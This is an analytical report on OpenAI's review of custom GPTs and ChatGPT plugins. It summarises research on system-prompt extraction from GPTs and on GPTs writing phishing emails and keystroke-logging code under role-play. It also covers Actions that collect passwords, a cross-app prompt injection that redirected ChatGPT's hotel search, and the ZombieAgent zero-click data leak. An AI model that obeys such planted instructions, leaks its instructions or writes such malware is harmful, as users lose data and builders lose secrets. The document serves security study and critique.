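The clearest rule-breaking involved login credentials, which OpenAI did not allow Actions to collect. Wu and colleagues found that 9.1 per cent of GPTs with Actions had one that requested them. Most of these requests were for API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and some of the fields may have been meant for the builder's own key rather than the user's. Only 0.7 per cent, or about 40 GPTs, had an Action that requested passwords. When the researchers tried one of these, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, it asked for a user name and password and said it needed them for OAuth, although OAuth is designed so that users don't have to hand over their passwords.

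Some builders added Actions for advertising. Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, had one Action that received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, which it needed to find a recipe. Its advertising Action received the user's whole question, including health details. All the Actions in a GPT worked from the same conversation, and OpenAI did not isolate them, so one Action could receive information the user had meant for another. The GPT's page did not show which Actions the GPT contained.

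Many of the privacy policies builders supplied for their Actions were useless. Wu and colleagues managed to download policies for 94 per cent of the Actions and found many duplicates. Among the policies that appeared at least four times, 27 per cent were empty and about a third belonged to some other service, such as GitHub or Google. A few were OpenAI's own privacy policy.

The researchers then used software to compare each policy with the Action's specification. They report in their abstract that only 5.8 per cent of Actions "clearly" disclosed their data collection, but their detailed results also count vague statements as disclosure. The test was also strict, and almost half of the Actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they collected.

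The true share of fully disclosed Actions is probably higher than 5.8 per cent, perhaps a good deal higher. When two people checked a sample of the software's verdicts, about one in seven of its findings of a missing or incorrect disclosure were wrong. The software often failed, for example, to treat a policy covering "all user input" as also covering the user's questions. One such error could make a fully disclosed Action look incompletely disclosed.

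### GPTs that leaked instructions or wrote phishing emails

Two studies from 2025 tested GPTs by talking to them. Wei and colleagues tried to make 10,000 GPTs, ranging from popular to obscure, reveal their hidden instructions. Simple requests worked on 95.1 per cent, and disguised requests, some refined by hand, brought the total to 98.8 per cent. For about half of the rest, the researchers pieced together an approximation of the instructions through longer conversations.

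A model can invent instructions when asked for them, so Wei and colleagues repeated the simple attack on 500 GPTs. They mostly got nearly identical text each time. About a fifth of the 10,000 GPTs had instructions telling the model to keep them secret. Of these, 77.5 per cent still revealed them in response to the simplest requests, though longer defences with worked examples of refusals were more effective.

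Leaked instructions mainly harm builders, and a review could hardly have prevented the leaks. The model has to read the instructions to follow them, and a builder can do little more than tell it not to repeat them.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for seven weaknesses, including leaked instructions and harmful answers to requests framed as role-play. In these tests, 91.2 per cent of GPTs wrote a phishing email, a fake message designed to steal login details, and 69.5 per cent wrote code for secretly recording what somebody types. Fewer than one GPT in 200 showed none of the seven weaknesses. The paper describes a sample of 14,904 GPTs, but its counts by category add up to only about 4,650, so the percentages seem to be based on less than a third of the sample.

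Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customising a model makes it less secure. GPT-4, for instance, refused to write the phishing email. Rodriguez and colleagues, however, found that plain GPT-4 broke the rules about as often as the GPTs did. The two studies used different requests, so both could be right. But Rodriguez and colleagues compared answers for hundreds of GPTs, while Ogundoyin and colleagues give a single pass or fail for each base model and weakness. Many of the GPTs in the Ogundoyin study also identified their base model as GPT-4 Turbo, which is not among the eight base models in the comparison.

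They recommend that stores like OpenAI's run automated vulnerability tests before publishing a GPT. If OpenAI had required GPTs to pass all seven tests, it would have had to reject more than 99 per cent of those they tested, including many recipe helpers whose builders had never thought about phishing. The tests would have been more useful for deciding what OpenAI's base models should refuse.

### Which of these flaws could a review have caught?

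| Where the flaw lay | Examples | How OpenAI could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| In the submission | Actions that requested passwords; empty or borrowed privacy policies | Read the specification and open the policy |
| In how the product behaved | PluginLab's missing identity check; Kesem AI's unchecked return address; Chat with Code's missing confirmation | Try the product with test accounts |
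| In OpenAI's platform | ChatGPT's guessable login value; Actions that were not isolated from one another; GPTs that leaked their instructions | Test ChatGPT itself |

OpenAI has the least excuse for missing flaws that were in the submissions themselves. It already had the specifications, and Wu and colleagues screened thousands of them with one of OpenAI's own models. Software could also have opened each privacy policy and flagged the empty ones. OpenAI would have had to repeat the check, since a policy that was fine at submission could disappear later. Even then, it would not have known what developers did with the data.

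Testing would have taken more work, but it might have caught the flaw that exposed private GitHub files. OpenAI could have limited the most careful tests to products that connected to outside services. Among the 2023 plugins, it could have started with the 51 that used OAuth. If 4.6 per cent of the roughly 330,000 public GPTs had Actions, as in Wu and colleagues' sample, there would have been about 15,000 to test. Developers could change their services at any time, so passing a test would not have guaranteed that a product stayed safe.

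Users depended on OpenAI to catch flaws in ChatGPT itself through its own testing and to act on reports from outsiders. In 2023, OpenAI fixed the login flaw that Salt reported, but it gave little or no reply to Embrace The Red's repeated warnings about plugins that acted without confirmation.

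## Is the review of today's apps and plugins stricter?

The review is stricter on paper, but it is much harder to say how well it works in practice. A GPT builder needed a public profile and, if the GPT had public Actions, a link to a privacy policy for each. A developer who submits a plugin that connects to an outside service must also prove their identity, give OpenAI a working test account and declare everything the plugin can do. OpenAI also keeps checking the plugin after listing it.

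### The route to a listing

For a plugin with an MCP connection, OpenAI sets out this route:

1. The developer verifies their identity, either as an individual or as a business. The directory displays the verified name.
2. The developer uploads the plugin. Software checks the listing details and scans any skills.
3. The developer proves control of the web domain that hosts the outside service by placing a code from OpenAI there. OpenAI's software then connects to the server and reads its list of tools, the separate operations that the model can request, such as searching a user's notes.
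4. The developer supplies a demo account with sample data, a video, five test requests that the plugin should fulfil and three that it should not.
5. The developer confirms that the plugin follows OpenAI's policies and submits it for review.
6. OpenAI emails its decision. A rejected developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the email. An approved developer chooses when to publish.

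OpenAI mentions a "review team" but doesn't promise that a person will try every plugin. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says only that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". Still, the company's list of common reasons for rejection suggests that a person or software does run the plugins. The reasons include a demo login that fails, a test request that gives the wrong result, and a server that returns personal data its privacy policy doesn't mention.

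Each tool must carry three labels stating whether it only reads information, whether it can do something destructive such as deleting a file, and whether it deals with the open internet or other outside parties. ChatGPT's safeguards depend partly on these labels, so a wrong one can be dangerous. If a plugin like Chat with Code labelled a tool that changes files as read-only, ChatGPT might not ask the user to confirm the changes.

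The developer writes the test requests. OpenAI's sample submission, for a note-taking plugin, gives "Delete all my notes" as a request the plugin should not carry out. Tests like this help find broken plugins, but a dishonest developer will choose tests that the plugin passes.

Plugins made only of skills get a lighter review that doesn't require test requests or a video. OpenAI scans the skills for sensitive information, unnecessary requests for access and instructions that may conflict with safe behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*.

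### What OpenAI changed during 2026

Many of the rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* were already in its *Apps SDK* documentation in early 2026. Both ban impersonation, advertising and the collection of passwords, and both require products to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17. But OpenAI has changed several other rules.

| Subject | Earlier in 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool labels | Developers justified each label in writing | No written justification; developers can appeal if software flags a label |
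| Changes to a published plugin's tools | New version and new review | Automated checks |
| Web pages embedded in a plugin | Discouraged, and often refused wide release | Allowed from the developer's own domain, with an explanation |
| Privacy policy | No need to state how long the developer keeps data | Must state it |
| Hidden instructions to the model | No specific rule | Forbidden, even in encoded form |

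The first three changes make things easier for developers, and the first two also shift work from people to software. The last two add new requirements. Another new rule bans catch-all tools that could run operations the developer never listed for review.

OpenAI changed its mind more than once about requiring developers' written justifications for their labels. At one point it made them compulsory in the submission form to prevent avoidable rejections, according to its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*. Dropping them may not matter much, since a developer's explanation never proved that a label was right.

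### Four old failures under the present rules

| Earlier failure | Present rule | Check that could catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT that claimed to come from ChatGPT itself | No impersonation, and no suggestion that OpenAI made or endorses the plugin | Identity verification; reading the name and description | A plugin that poses as somebody else only in conversation |
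| A "girlfriend" GPT | Must suit users aged 13 to 17 | Reading the description; scanning the skills | A mild companion, which the rules may allow; a persona that the server supplies later |
| An Action that asked for passwords | No collecting passwords, API keys or login codes | Scanning the data each tool requests | A tool whose reply tells the user to type in a password |
| A login page that didn't check the return address | Login must be transparent and request only necessary permissions | Trying a wrong return address | The same flaw, if OpenAI doesn't run this test |

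The biggest improvement is probably in checking for password requests. OpenAI also banned Actions from collecting passwords, but Wu and colleagues read the Actions' specifications and found some that requested them. OpenAI now scans much the same information before a plugin goes live. Its submission form lets developers set up connections with OAuth or without a login, but not with an API key. OpenAI also requires the links in a listing to work and to identify the same publisher as the submission, which should catch many of the empty and borrowed privacy policies that Wu and colleagues found.

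The old companionship ban is gone, so a reviewer would have to decide whether a particular companion bot was suitable for a 13-year-old. OpenAI plans to allow adult products once it has appropriate age checks.

The login flaw is the most likely of the four to get past review. A reviewer with one demo account can confirm that logging in works, but wouldn't notice that the login page also accepts an attacker's return address. OpenAI's guidelines and submission guide don't mention a test for this. However, according to the early 2026 documentation, ChatGPT refuses to connect unless the login service supports PKCE, a safeguard that ties a login code to the session that started it. PKCE would have helped against the 2023 flaw in which an attacker sent a victim the attacker's own code. It probably wouldn't have stopped Kesem AI's mistake, because an attacker could start the login and trick the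 victim into finishing it.

### What can change after approval

As in 2023, the program behind a plugin's tools normally runs on the developer's own server. OpenAI has no copy of the program, but it keeps a copy of each tool's definition, which includes its description, labels and the data it requests. OpenAI scans the server daily and compares the tools there with the approved definitions. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If the developer changes a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes.

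This fixes a serious weakness in the 2023 plugin store, where such changes reached users at once. If a flight-search tool starts asking for passport numbers, the new field now has to pass a check by OpenAI's software before ChatGPT will use it.

OpenAI says developers must still upload a new version for review if they edit the listing details or the skills, and submit a new plugin if they move the server to a different domain.

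But the developer can change the program and the answers it returns without any review, as long as the tool's definition stays accurate. A recipe plugin could start selling users' ingredient lists to advertisers, and the daily scan would detect no change. This would break OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI would have to find out some other way. OpenAI asks developers to keep the demo account available for later reviews, though a developer could program the server to recognise that account and follow the rules only for that account. OpenAI also investigates reports from users and can remove any plugin without notice.

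GPTs turned into plugins appear to need a review before entering the public directory. The guidelines cover every plugin listed there, and OpenAI's submission guide contains no exception for former GPTs. Pickaxe, a software vendor, reports that the migration turns a GPT's instructions into a skill, but that builders must rebuild custom Actions separately. Since few GPTs had Actions, most would probably become skills-only plugins and get the lighter review.

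GPTs that used outside services may have more trouble. OpenAI doesn't currently let developers add an MCP server to an existing skills-only plugin, so some builders may have to create a new plugin. It also refuses packages that refer to an app already in the directory, so a GPT that relied on somebody else's app probably can't get a public listing as it stands.

### A flaw that appears only when apps are combined

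A plugin that behaves well on its own can still interfere with another one. For *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied all 888 apps that were in the directory on 4 May 2026. There had been 122 in December 2025, and 369 were added in March alone.

All the apps used in a conversation share the text that the model reads. An app can add messages to this text, such as a request to summarise search results. Wang and colleagues built a sightseeing app that misused this feature. When a user asked for viewpoints near Tokyo, the app gave a genuine list but also told the model that the user actually needed to go to Osaka. When the user later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT used another app to search for one in Osaka. The user would probably have blamed the hotel app, which had done nothing wrong.

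In a more aggressive version, ChatGPT used the hotel app when the user hadn't asked for a hotel. Both attacks worked on all six models tested, though the researchers don't report how often. They also found undocumented settings that could hide the planted message from the user and make the model give it higher priority. None of the published apps whose code they could analyse used these settings.

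The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as a problem with the model's behaviour, not a flaw in the platform. The undocumented settings were still available in May.

Reviewing apps one at a time may miss this kind of attack. A reviewer who tried only the sightseeing app would see a normal list of viewpoints, and the developer could keep the harmful message on the server until after approval. Testing apps together would hardly help, because 888 apps form almost 394,000 possible pairs and the developer could still wait until the tests were over to send the message.

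Wang and colleagues want OpenAI to separate what each app contributes to the conversation, record where each piece of text came from, and require the user's permission before one app can affect another. They admit that this would only reduce the risk, because the model would still have to read what each app returns.

The researchers never submitted their malicious app for review, so they haven't shown that OpenAI would have approved it. OpenAI's latest guidelines also forbid hidden instructions in plugin and tool descriptions. Instructions placed in tool descriptions were another attack that worked in the researchers' tests. A scan could catch them, but not a message that the server sends later.

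Better vetting of apps would not prevent attacks in which no app is at fault. Radware (2026), a security company, described one such attack, called ZombieAgent, in which hidden instructions in an email, document or web page could make ChatGPT leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

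### Complaints from critics and developers

Wang and colleagues call the review "porous", partly because OpenAI had not published security criteria like those of Apple and Google. The latest guidelines are more detailed about what plugins must not do, but they still don't describe how OpenAI tests a plugin's security.

Developers complain that the review is slow, unreliable or inconsistent. In November 2026, one developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that OpenAI had rejected a plugin for accepting the names of medicines and medical conditions, although similar plugins were in the directory. Another described a "painful" submission process, and others reported scans that never ran or never finished. In October, a developer complained on the same forum that the system kept asking for an identity check they had already completed.

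These are individual complaints, and developers who had no trouble have little reason to post. The rejected medical plugin may also have differed from the listed ones in a relevant way. OpenAI bans the collection of protected health information, and it isn't clear how the ban applies to a reference tool where users might type their own diagnosis. The reports of stuck scans are more worrying for users, because OpenAI relies on these scans to check changes to published plugins.

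OpenAI now gives no estimate of how long a review takes and won't speed one up on request, though in 2023 it told plugin developers when to expect an answer.

### Who answers for a plugin?

OpenAI puts much of the responsibility on developers, as it did with GPT builders in its service terms. Plugin developers must confirm that they follow OpenAI's policies and their own privacy policy, and that they give users a support contact. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin for any reason, but this doesn't oblige it to find bad ones.

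OpenAI's guidelines and submission guides contain no figures on how many plugins it has rejected or removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of submissions it rejects, or how often it removes plugins it had approved.

### Why the stakes rose in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI made plugins much more prominent. Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, that developers can now build interactive panels that people use while they chat, and that ChatGPT would start suggesting apps when one might help with the user's task. Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check* counted these changes among the five that mattered out of more than 20 launches that day. OpenAI wants to turn ChatGPT into an app store for AI, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI*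 (2026).

People had to search for the political chatbots of 2024, and few did, but ChatGPT can now suggest plugins to people who aren't looking for them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly audience at 1.2 billion. If ChatGPT suggested a plugin to one in a thousand of those people, 1.2 million would see it, and many might reasonably assume that OpenAI was recommending it.

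OpenAI had been experimenting with suggestions since December 2025, choosing them based on the conversation and people's app usage and preferences. It says few plugins will get this promotion when they are first published, and developers can't request it. People can find the others only by searching or following a link, so a bad plugin that OpenAI doesn't promote may never reach many users.

But OpenAI's stated criteria for promotion are usefulness and user satisfaction, and it doesn't mention an extra safety check. User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a product follows the rules, as the popularity of the cheating tool BypassGPT showed.
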